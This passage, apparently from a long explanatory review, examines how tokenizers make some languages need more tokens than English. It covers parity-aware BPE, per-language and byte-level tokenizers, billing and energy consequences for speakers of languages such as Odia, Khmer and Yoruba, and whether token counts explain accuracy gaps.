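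Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, gave the method a harder test. They used English and ten languages spoken in Southeast Asia, and 60% of the sentences in their tokenizer's training text were English. Of a million sentences, 1,253 were in Khmer and 236 in Lao. They compared the method with ordinary BPE and two methods that start from bytes. MYTE gives short codes to morphemes (meaningful parts of words). The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has no vocabulary of words or word parts and instead groups bytes into "patches" as it reads. In the table, "Latin" covers Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "Abugida" covers Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, whose scripts attach vowels to consonants. The last column gives the length of one training text, about 90% of it English, under each method.

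| Method | Average premium | Latin | Abugida | Tokens in the same training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 1.73 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 72 billion |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 82 billion |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 269 billion |
| BLT | 2.87 | 2.36 | 3.38 | 42 billion (patches) |

Parity-aware BPE removed most of the premium for the Abugida scripts. MYTE had nearly the same average premium, but it split the training text into 3.7 times as many tokens as ordinary BPE did. Under ordinary BPE, users of Abugida scripts pay 2.18 times as much as English users and 1.68 times as much as users of the four Latin-script languages. Lee and colleagues mistakenly give 1.68 as the comparison with English.

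This time, the parity-aware tokenizer made the training text 14% longer, and the model that used it scored slightly lower on three English tests. Foroutan and colleagues had found no loss of compression, but they gave every language equal weight, so savings in Hindi could make up for losses in English. Those savings are too small to do so in a text that is 90% English. The lack of Lao and Khmer text may also have hurt, because a program that has to keep choosing pairs from 236 Lao sentences will soon add strings that hardly occur anywhere else.

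Pursuing parity worsened compression more when the vocabulary was larger. With 45,000 entries, average compression was 3% worse than with ordinary BPE, and with 135,000 it was 11% worse. The premium also rose, from 1.15 to 1.25, because the rule only helps whichever language is worst off and doesn't stop compression of English from improving faster than that of the other languages.

The method also needs a parallel text, which many small languages lack. Foroutan and colleagues tested a version that uses target compression rates instead, but it lowered the Gini coefficient only to 0.040.

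### More languages, or a vocabulary for each

Developers can also train a tokenizer on many more languages than the model will mainly use. In *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere trained pairs of models for Europe, for Asia, and for the Middle East and India. One model in each pair had a tokenizer trained on the languages of its region, and the other had a tokenizer trained on all 62 languages in the study. All the tokenizers had 250,000 entries.

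Abagyan and colleagues then trained the models further on all the languages, and another model judged their answers against reference answers. In languages from outside the region, models with the regional tokenizer won 12% to 23% of the comparisons, and those with the broad tokenizer won 30% to 42%. The broad tokenizer lowered average scores on English tests by 0.1 points in two regions and 0.9 in the third. The models with the broad tokenizer had also seen a little text in the added languages from the start, which could explain some of the gain, but the advantage remained when Abagyan and colleagues left that text out. These results measure how easily a model can take on a new language later, not how many tokens the language needs.

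Altıntaş and Raffel (2026), in *MoTo*, replaced the single tokenizer with 21 small ones, each trained for one language with a vocabulary of 8,000 entries. The combined vocabulary has about 120,000 entries rather than 168,000 because many languages share strings. A program identifies the language of a text and sends it to that language's tokenizer.

Each language can then have its own rules for where to cut a text before merging. The widely used rules from GPT-2 and GPT-4 split off English endings such as the 'd in "I'd". In Turkish, they split *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey") into *Türkiye*, *'d* and *e*. MoTo keeps such words whole, and it improved parity for all twenty non-English languages.

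A model of about one billion parameters scored higher with MoTo than with Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages, and about the same in English. Ordinary multilingual tokenizers trained on the same mix of text also beat Llama's in most languages, so part of the improvement came from the mix. English users would probably still see higher token counts, because a vocabulary of 8,000 entries has to split many English words that Llama's keeps whole. MoTo is also weak on text that mixes languages, such as Hinglish, because it picks one tokenizer for the whole text. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) describes a related design in which the part for each language compresses text about as well as a tokenizer built for that language alone.

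### Adding tokens to a finished model

These methods require a developer to choose the tokenizer before training the model. A university or start-up that builds on a finished model has fewer options. It can add a token to the vocabulary, but the model has no embedding, or list of numbers, to represent that token.

Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added new tokens to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, without training it further. Each new token is a single character that the model's tokenizer had split into several pieces, so an Amharic character that had taken up to three tokens then takes one. They tried several methods for finding an embedding for each new token. The simplest, averaging the embeddings of the old pieces, worked best on average.

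To check whether the model treats the new token like the old pieces, Churchill and Skiena ran the same sentences through it in both forms and scored how closely its final internal states matched in direction. A score of 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The average over 12 languages was 0.81, with 0.98 for traditional Chinese and 0.62 for Amharic. They did not test the model on real tasks, and they warn that these scores may not predict how well it does on them.

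New tokens are harder for the model to write than to read. The old pieces remain in the vocabulary, so when the model is about to write an Amharic character, it divides its probability between the new token and the first of the old pieces, and a wrong token may become the most probable. One solution Churchill and Skiena suggest is to use the new tokens only for input. But users would then save nothing on output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

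Single-character tokens also can't bring a text below one token per character. Tokens for whole words would save more, but the savings have been disappointing so far. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads single bytes needs no tokenizer training, and no language can crowd another out of its vocabulary. But the same text still takes more bytes in some languages than in others, as the premiums for ByT5 showed.

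In 2026, Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a byte model by cutting its vocabulary to 384 entries and training it further on about five billion bytes. The new model kept most of its ability, with losses of four to six points on some tests, and got better at tasks that depend on spelling. But it writes one byte at a time. On the same hardware, it produced Chinese characters at about a quarter of the original model's speed and took 6.5 times as long to read a 64,000-byte input.

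Converting to bytes would do little for parity between Chinese and English. The original tokenizer averages 3.84 bytes per Chinese token and 4.35 per English token. Reading bytes multiplies the token counts by these numbers, so the ratio of Chinese to English tokens falls by only about 12%.

Grouping bytes into patches recovers some speed but can bring the inequality back. BLT starts a new patch wherever a small helper model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. If the helper was trained on a lot of English and very little Lao, its predictions for Lao will be uncertain almost everywhere, so BLT will split Lao text into many short patches. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why BLT had the highest premiums in their comparison.

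Recent results on how well such models predict text are mixed. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), a small model with a BPE tokenizer predicted text, code and mathematics between 4.9% and 9.3% better than one that grouped bytes into fixed patches. In *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), which compared models on the 200 languages of FLORES-200, the pure byte model did best on average and the one with a tokenizer did poorly. Bytes may therefore help most with languages that a tokenizer covers badly, though they currently make every language slower to process.

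### How far the premium is the developer's choice

The case for calling the premium a choice is strongest for scripts that developers have neglected. With the same training text and vocabulary size, Lee and colleagues changed a single rule to make parity-aware BPE, which reduced the average premium of the five Abugida languages from 2.18 to 1.22. That removed about four fifths of their excess over English. The scripts and the length of the texts did not change.

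Developers have less room to reduce the premium for languages in Latin letters. The same change lowered it for Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese only from 1.30 to 1.26. French lies in between. Serval's two-language tokenizer still had a French premium of 1.17, so between a third and two thirds of the commercial French premium disappears when the tokenizer covers only French and English. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of the rest comes from script and how much from text length. Serval's result of 0.75 shows that the rest is not a fixed minimum, but he reached it by disadvantaging English.

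A language's premium can also fall while its speakers pay more. Lee and colleagues report ratios to English, and the English count itself went up. Suppose it rose by 14%, like the training text as a whole. A passage that took 100 tokens in English would then take 114. The same passage would go from 218 tokens to 139 in a typical Abugida language, but from 130 to about 144 in a typical Latin-script language, so an Indonesian speaker would pay more than before.

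On these figures, English users would need 14 more tokens, while users of Abugida scripts would need 79 fewer. The saving is larger than the loss because the English entries removed are the least useful ones. An entry for "flugelhorn" saves three tokens each time the word appears, but the word is rare, while an entry for a common Khmer syllable would save tokens in nearly every sentence.

For the developer, though, 14 extra tokens on every English passage outweigh the savings on other languages if nine tenths of the text a model handles is English. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the parity-aware model took 87 hours to train on the same text, compared with 68 for ordinary BPE. A company that wants to keep its computing costs down therefore has a reason to favour English, even when a different vocabulary would save speakers of Khmer or Lao far more than it would cost anyone else.

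## Bills, waiting time and energy

A premium measured on translated sentences is only a starting point for calculating a bill, because a request usually contains more than the user's own words. Most published costs come from multiplying a premium by a list price and an assumed amount of traffic. A few studies instead count the tokens models used while working on a task.

### A support bot in Indian languages

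Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly cost of a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats. They assumed that a chat in English would have 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the English bill is

100,000 × (800 × $2.50 + 400 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $600

The English cost was 56,640 rupees at the exchange rate of 5 November 2026. The cost for each other language is the English cost multiplied by that language's premium. This gives 102,829 rupees for Marathi, which has a premium of 1.82, and 283,601 rupees for Odia, which has a premium of 5.01. The table gives monthly costs in thousands of rupees for four models.

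| Model | English | Hinglish | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 72.6 | 89.1 | 97.3 | 102.8 | 283.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.8 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

These estimates assume that the bot replies in the customer's language and that the conversation has the same content as it would in English. Except for Hinglish, the premiums come from the Wikipedia sentences in FLORES-200, which may not represent complaints about a late parcel well. The prices include no discounts.

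Which model is cheaper can also depend on the language. DeepSeek Flash costs less than GPT-5 mini in English but more in Hindi and Marathi. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, which would make Flash cheaper in those languages too. Still, a developer who compares models by their English costs could choose the more expensive one for Hindi-speaking customers.

### English instructions and stored text

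A real support bot also has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and the model reads before every chat. If the instructions are in English, the premium doesn't apply to them. Let F be the cost of this fixed English text, V the cost of the conversation in English and P the premium. The bot then costs

(F + P × V) ÷ (F + V)

times as much as it would in English. In the GPT-4o example, a system prompt of 5,000 tokens adds 1.25 cents to a conversation that costs 0.6 cents in English. The Marathi bot now costs 26% more than the English one instead of 82% more. The difference in money is still about half a cent per chat, because both bots pay the same amount for the instructions.

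Caching makes repeated text cheaper. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. The saving depends on how the developer arranges the prompts. *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows* (2026) found little reuse in a coding system with several agents, because the agents' prompts began differently.

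If stored input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 5,000 tokens of English instructions add only 0.125 cents per chat. Both bots use these instructions, so both become cheaper by the same amount, and the Marathi surcharge rises from 26% to 67%. Caching narrows the difference in money only when the stored text is in Marathi, as the earlier turns of a long conversation would be.

### Long agent sessions

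Earlier turns make up most of the input when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps such as searching files and running programs. Serval simulated an agent that adds 5,000 tokens of English at each turn and sends the whole history again. In French, with the premium of 1.41 on Google's tokenizer, it adds 7,050. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. The total input costs are then:

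| After turn | English | French | French surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $4.06 | $5.72 | 41% |
| 40 | $8.20 | $17.40 | 112% |
| 80 | $56.60 | $85.64 | 51% |

The French prompt passes 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, because it has 1.41 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. The ratio falls again once the higher price also applies to the English requests.

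Without the price threshold, the surcharge would stay at 41%, but the extra cost would still grow from 23 cents after ten turns to 86 cents after twenty. The French agent also fills a 128,000-token context window sooner, at turn 19 compared with turn 26 for the English agent.

Serval's simulation doesn't include caching, which would reduce these amounts. If everything except the newest text cost a tenth of the normal price on both sides of the threshold, 40 turns would cost $1.18 in English and $2.40 in French. The French surcharge would still be 103%, but the difference would shrink from $9.20 to $1.22.

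### What completed tasks cost

These calculations don't account for the longer answers or extra turns that a model may need in some languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) included them by testing models on multi-turn tasks in 30 languages and multiplying the number of tokens in the transcripts by each model's list price. Across all the models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. All 29 other languages cost more than English on GPT-5.4, and all but Chinese did on Claude Opus 4.8.

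The median model cost 2.2 times as much to use in Irish as in English. Apertus, an open Swiss model, cost 15 times as much. Irish uses Latin letters, and languages in Latin letters rarely have premiums above 3, so the tokenizer can't explain most of that gap. Apertus probably wrote far more text in Irish or took more turns. Google's Gemma 4 scored more points per dollar in twelve languages than in English, and almost twice as many in Portuguese. Portuguese takes more tokens than English for the same text, so Gemma must have written less in Portuguese or scored higher.

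According to a social media video with over 2.6 million views, writing prompts in Chinese makes AI coding 40% cheaper. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. They gave three models the bug reports in English and in Chinese translation.

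| Model | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) |
| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 27 of 49 (55.1%) |

All three models did worse in Chinese, although with so few tasks the gaps could be due to chance. The table leaves out runs that didn't finish. Ren and colleagues suspect that longer Chinese prompts caused some of these runs to hit a token limit. If the unfinished runs count as failures, MiniMax solved 48% of the tasks in Chinese.

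Ren and colleagues also report that MiniMax used 1.28 times as many input tokens per task in Chinese as in English, but this figure is unreliable. The English average of 298,720 tokens over 50 runs and the Chinese average of 382,974 over 39 runs both give a total of about 14.94 million. The totals for the other two models also match between languages. It looks as if the same total was divided by a different number of finished runs, in which case the ratio doesn't measure the effect of using Chinese. The experiment therefore doesn't support the 40% claim, but it also doesn't establish how many tokens Chinese saves or wastes.

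Their formula for comparing costs is still useful:

expected cost per solved task = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If each attempt cost the same in both languages, GPT-5.4-mini would cost 38% more per solved task in Chinese, or 50% more if unfinished runs count as failures. The formula assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt and that another attempt has the same chance of success. Software tests often reveal a bad bug fix, but a model that misread a bug report may well misread it again.

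The premium's effect on the bill can depend on the language in which a model reasons. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token answer in English. If it still reasons in English when the question is in Marathi, only the answer becomes longer, and the total output rises by 14%. If it reasons in Marathi, both the reasoning and the answer become longer, and the total rises by 82%. Reasoning made up more than three quarters of GLM-5's output in the coding tasks, so the language of the reasoning could affect the bill more than the language of the answer. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned study that would compare languages under three fixed limits on reasoning tokens, but it has no results yet.

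### Waiting for the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the prompt, processing many tokens in parallel. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for the earlier text from memory. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identifies this movement of data as a major cost. The waiting time is roughly

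time to read the prompt + (output tokens × time per output token)

In most conversations, most of the wait is for the model to generate its output. Assuming 50 tokens per second, the support bot's answer takes 8 seconds in English (400 tokens), about 15 in Marathi and 40 in Odia. A customer who reads the answer as it appears may hardly notice the difference, since even the Odia text would appear faster than most people read. The delay matters more when nothing useful appears until the model has finished, as with an agent that must finish each step before starting the next.

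This calculation assumes that a token takes equally long in every language, but some methods for speeding up models could make that untrue. In one method, a small "drafter" model proposes several tokens, which the large model then checks together. If the drafter is bad at Odia, the large model will reject more of its proposals and the answer will take longer. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) describes earlier work in which tuning drafters to the target language shortened response times in tasks such as translation.

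Other systems use a large model only when a small one has low confidence in its answer. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested this approach in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and the large model was more accurate in all 36 comparisons. If the small model has low confidence more often in Urdu, more Urdu questions will go through both models, and people asking in Urdu will wait longer.

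There are few direct measurements of how delay varies by language. Token counts give a reasonable first guess at the gap between languages for a single model that generates every token in the same way, but the gap may be quite different in a commercial service that generates some tokens differently.

### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

*The Token Tax* (2025), a study of African languages, concludes that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. By the same reasoning, training on a language that needs five times as many tokens would cost 25 times as much.

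The argument comes from attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Twice as many tokens form about four times as many pairs. But a model also does a great deal of computation once per token, and that only doubles. The total computation for reading n tokens is therefore

C(n) = a·n + b·n²

where b·n² is the attention part. If r = b·n ÷ a is the ratio of attention to everything else, doubling n multiplies the total by

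2 × (1 + 2r) ÷ (1 + r)

Doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles a model's computation when attention is a small share of the work, and comes close to quadrupling it only when attention is nearly all of the work. In a standard model, the ratio of attention's computation to the rest is roughly n ÷ 12d, where n is the number of tokens before doubling and d is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a d of 4,096, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 multiplies its computation by about 2.04, going from 10,000 to 20,000 by about 2.3, and going from 50,000 to 100,000 by about 3.

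Serval calculates that attention takes 1.85 to 2.5 times as much computation for French premiums between 1.36 and 1.58. He doesn't infer anything about time or energy from this, because attention is only one part of the total computation and some models restrict it to nearby text.

*The Token Tax* applies the claim to training, where it is even weaker. Developers usually cut training text into windows of a fixed length, so a text with twice as many tokens fills twice as many windows, and even the attention computation only doubles. It would grow faster only if the developer also lengthened the windows to fit the same content.

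The experiment by Lee and colleagues, reported earlier, does not support the claim. Parity-aware BPE made the training text 14% longer and training took 28% longer, close to the 30% that squaring would predict, but attention can't explain this because the windows were fixed in length. A single pair of runs may differ for other reasons, such as how busy the hardware was.

At a constant price per token, twice as many tokens cost twice as much, so providers' bills don't follow the quadratic rule either. The cost of Serval's agent roughly quadruples when the number of turns doubles, but this happens in English as well as in French.

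### Energy

Providers charge by the token, but electricity use doesn't closely follow the token count. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured a small Llama model on an Nvidia H200 processor handling 16 requests together, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. Lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 raised the total energy from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. About 51 times as much output took only about five times as much energy, because the model had to process the same prompts either way.

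If energy rose evenly between those two points, a premium of 2 that lengthened an answer from 200 tokens to 400 would increase energy use by about 63%. That figure counts only the longer answer. In most conversations the prompt is in the same language, so reading it would take more energy too.

Longer texts can also make a server less efficient. Servers save energy by processing requests in batches, so that each fetch of the model's parameters serves several users. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured the savings for 10-token answers. Batches of 16 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.31 when the context was 512 tokens, but only by 1.17 when it was 4,000. Reading a long prompt already keeps the processor busy, and batching does little to reduce that work. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, long answers reduce the number of conversations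 a server can handle at once, because the stored results for each conversation take up memory.

*Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, the energy for reading each token stayed constant as the batch size increased. The energy for writing each token fell at first and levelled off at batches of about four prompts. Reading twice as many prompts therefore took about twice the energy, but this comparison doesn't test the effect of doubling each prompt's length.

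Because of these effects, the energy gap between two languages could be smaller or larger than the token gap. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* rightly proposes measuring energy directly instead of deriving it from token counts. The comparison also has to keep the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests (the batch size) the same, since batch size alone can change the energy per token severalfold.

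### Who receives the bill

Developers who offer a product in several languages can absorb the extra cost, charge everyone a little more, charge more for some languages than others, or leave a language out. In the GPT-4o example, Odia costs about 227,000 rupees a month more than English for the same number of chats. A company with few Odia-speaking customers might decide to serve them in Hindi or English, and those customers would then have the extra effort of using another language.

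A monthly subscription costs the same in any language but may provide less use in some. If the allowance is measured in tokens, one that covers 1,000 short chats in English covers about 550 in Marathi and 200 in Odia, at GPT-4o's token premiums. If it is measured in messages, the provider pays for the extra computation and earns less from the Odia subscriber. Providers of free services also pay for the extra computation. A provider could recover that money by raising prices for everyone, and English speakers would then pay part of the cost.

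Some people run a small model on their own phone or computer, often because their internet connection is poor. No provider bills them, but running the model drains the device's battery. *Multilinguality at the Edge* lists energy and memory as the main limits on this kind of use.

High token costs and low incomes often go together, as Ahia and colleagues found in 2023. As a share of income, the cost for one user relative to an English-speaking user is

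premium × (English speaker's income ÷ other user's income)

Suppose an English speaker earns five times as much as a Marathi speaker and both pay for the same conversations on GPT-4o. The Marathi speaker spends about nine times as large a share of their income. If the conversations used the same number of tokens in both languages, the share would still be five times as large, so in this example the difference in income matters more than the tokenizer. Bills in dollars also vary with the exchange rate. If the dollar gains 10% against the rupee, an Indian customer pays 10% more in rupees. Sarvam avoids this problem for its Indian customers by charging in rupees.

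### Cheaper models and other ways to charge

For a developer whose customers speak Odia, switching from GPT-4o to a cheaper model is probably the quickest way to save money, provided the answers are good enough. Arimbur and colleagues point out that the price differences between models are larger than the premium for Odia. The English bot costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, and the Odia bot on Sarvam costs less than a tenth as much as the English bot on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

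The premium still matters even though users can switch models. English speakers can switch to Sarvam too, and would pay less there than Odia speakers. When a task needs an expensive model, Odia speakers pay five times as much as English speakers with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Another proposal is to charge by the character instead of the token. Petrov and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the disparity, because languages need different numbers of characters for the same content. In Serval's news text, the surcharge for French with GPT-4o's tokenizer would fall from 36% to 18%. The Chinese bug reports that Ren and colleagues used had about a quarter fewer characters than the English ones, so the Chinese user would pay less. Charging by the byte would be worse for scripts that need three bytes per character, and Shan would cost almost four times as much as English.

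Charging by the character would also give the provider a financial reason to fix the problem. At present, a high token count costs the customer money and brings the provider revenue. If the provider charged by the character, it would still have to process every token, so it would lose money on Khmer until it built a tokenizer that handled Khmer better. But it might instead raise the price per character for everyone, or drop the languages that cost it the most.

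A provider could also keep charging by the token and give each language a discount based on its premium. Marathi tokens on GPT-4o would then cost 55% of the normal price. This would bring bills for equal content closer together than charging by the character would. But the provider would have to identify the language of each request, and many requests mix several. A Marathi speaker who pastes in a long English document or code would get the discount on that text too, unless the provider priced each part of the prompt separately.

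## Answer quality across languages and dialects

Discounts can even out what users pay, but they don't improve the answers. In 2023, Ahia and colleagues concluded that speakers of many languages were paying more for poorer results. The best models of 2026 have closed most of the quality gap on standard tests, but cheaper models still do noticeably worse in some languages. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from the tokenizer.

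### Accuracy in 16 African languages

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin and colleagues tested eleven models on AfriMMLU, 9,000 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. Each has four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

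| Model | English | Average of 16 African languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 77.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| Aya 23 35B (Cohere) | 57.4 | 23.5 | 33.9 |

The gap averaged 30 points across all eleven models. Phi-4 answered 92% of the geography questions correctly in English and 29% in the African languages, little better than guessing.

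Lundin and colleagues then looked for a link between accuracy and fertility, the number of tokens per word. They left out o1 because its tokenizer is not public. For each of the other ten models and each of the five subjects, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility across the languages. All 50 lines showed lower accuracy at higher fertility, but only 24 slopes were statistically significant, and only 12 remained so after correction for the number of tests. In those 12 cases, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek R1 on global facts, which was not one of the 12, the drop was 0.2 points.

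In the version of *The Token Tax* presented at a workshop in March 2026, Lundin and colleagues gave 8 to 18 points as the general effect and called fertility a reliable predictor of accuracy. Their revised version is more cautious, though its regression results are the same. The statistics imply that each regression included 17 languages, one more than the 16 African languages. If the extra language is English or French, the slopes partly reflect the gap already shown in the table.

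The two models that reason before they answer, o1 and DeepSeek R1, had the smallest gaps. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model with the same tokenizer, yet R1's gap was a third smaller. Part of the reason may be that the prompt told every model to give only the letter of its answer, which kept V3 from working through the question first, as R1 could. The better answers required extra output tokens, though.

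### Do more tokens cause more mistakes?

When a language is rare in the training text, its fertility (the average number of tokens per word) is high, and the model also knows fewer of its words and facts. High fertility and low accuracy would therefore appear together even if splitting words did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

Splitting words into many tokens could do harm in at least two ways. First, developers often train a model on a fixed number of tokens, so the model learns from less text if the tokenizer splits it finely. In *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer, but only 100 gigabytes when each token was a single byte. Second, the model has to assemble the meaning of a split word from pieces that occur in many other words.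 *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an estimate by Lesci and colleagues that giving a string its own token can make a model assign it up to 17 times the probability it would have as two tokens.

Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, tried to control statistically for the amount of training text. On English tests, no measure of tokenizer quality predicted the scores of 22 models once Chiu allowed for their size. That may only mean that all the tokenizers handle English about equally well. Chiu then compared seven models in 11 languages. The best predictor was the share of words kept as a single token, where an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference within the data) went with 5.7 more points. The same increase in fertility went with 1.3 fewer points, a result that could have been due to chance.

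When Chiu added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a stand-in for training text, the effect of whole words fell to 4.3 points and fertility mattered even less. Wikipedia is a small part of a model's training text, so the remaining 4.3 points may still reflect the amount of training text in each language. Chiu also compared five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer. A tenfold increase in parameters added 34.9 points in English and 25.8 in Hindi. But Qwen2.5's developers probably trained it on far more English than Hindi, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that imbalance from the effect of how the tokenizer splits Hindi.

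A better test is to train the same model several times and change only the tokenizer. Meister did this with 46 tokenizers and 1.27-billion-parameter models, and measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. In the 31 languages the models had trained on, a one-standard-deviation increase in fertility worsened predictions by 0.018 bits per byte, or roughly 1.5%. On a grammar test in 24 languages, better compression did not significantly improve accuracy.

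The relationship even reversed when Meister included languages that were absent from the training text, and tokenizers that split text more finely tended to give better predictions. Meister's explanation is that a model given single bytes spreads probability over many options, while longer tokens learned from other languages lead it to make confident mistakes.

Meister also helped develop parity-aware BPE, the method that gives the next merge to the worst-served language. In this experiment, a tokenizer built that way treated languages most equally, but the model using it predicted text worse than models using most comparable tokenizers. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that the entries for small languages appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them well. If so, developers who want equal token counts without losing quality would have to change the training text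 as well as the tokenizer.

Fewer tokens can also make a model worse. Meister describes an experiment in which Lester and colleagues trained models on text compressed with programs such as gzip. This text was far more compact than an ordinary tokenizer's output, but the models did worse, presumably because the compressed pieces had no stable relation to words.

These experiments make it unlikely that tokenization alone explains a 30-point gap, but they don't show how much of the gap it does explain. Meister's models were too small to do better than chance at reading comprehension, and a loss in bits per byte doesn't translate directly into wrong answers.

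### The argument over word structure

Some linguistic differences, such as word structure, could make a language harder for any model. Turkish is agglutinative, so it builds long words from many parts, each with its own meaning. English and Spanish are fusional, so one ending can carry several meanings. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models predict agglutinative languages less well than fusional ones. The gap shrank most when models for both groups had equivalent amounts of training text, adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs. Arnett and Bergen concluded that the amount of text caused the gap and that word structure made no language inherently harder.

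Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute the evidence for this. They argue that the prediction scores are not comparable, because each language had its own tokenizer and test text. They also object to Arnett and Bergen's measure of whether tokens match the meaningful parts of words. It checks only whether the tokenizer splits a word between its stem and ending, so "gathered" split into eight single letters gets a perfect score. The averages for the two groups also hide large differences, since five fusional languages scored higher on this measure than Turkish.

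With equal training text, the remaining gap had a p-value of 0.077. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that the gap has disappeared. Poelman and colleagues want an experiment with parallel training and test text in many languages and several kinds of tokenizer, but existing parallel collections are mostly small. Their criticism leaves the role of word structure open but doesn't undermine the more general point that models do better in languages with more training text.

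### How far the gap has closed

Early versions of ChatGPT worked very poorly in some languages. When OpenAI tested its models on school science questions and their translations into African languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 80.3% right in English and 6.1% in Amharic. Guessing would have scored much higher than 6.1%, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 94.8% right in English and 71.4% in Amharic.

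Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions, as percentages of each model's score in English. The table compares them with the figures for older models in an October 2025 version of the same document.

| Language | Opus 4 (older) | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 3.5 (older) | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
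| Arabic | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The older figures come from a different translation of the same kind of exam, so small changes mean little, but the improvement in Yoruba is too large to dismiss. Its shortfall from English shrank from 21% to 4% between the two Opus models, and from 54% to 13% between the two Haiku models.

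Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest line, but a 13% drop from English to Yoruba is still large. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba and make more than twice as many mistakes. A developer who chooses a smaller model to save money may therefore be accepting a much larger loss of quality for Yoruba speakers than for English speakers.

Yoruba almost certainly still takes many more tokens than English on Claude, as it does on every tokenizer researchers have measured. But a high token count doesn't prevent a model from answering nearly as well as in English. For speakers of languages like Yoruba, the difference in price may now be larger than the difference in accuracy, at least with the best models.

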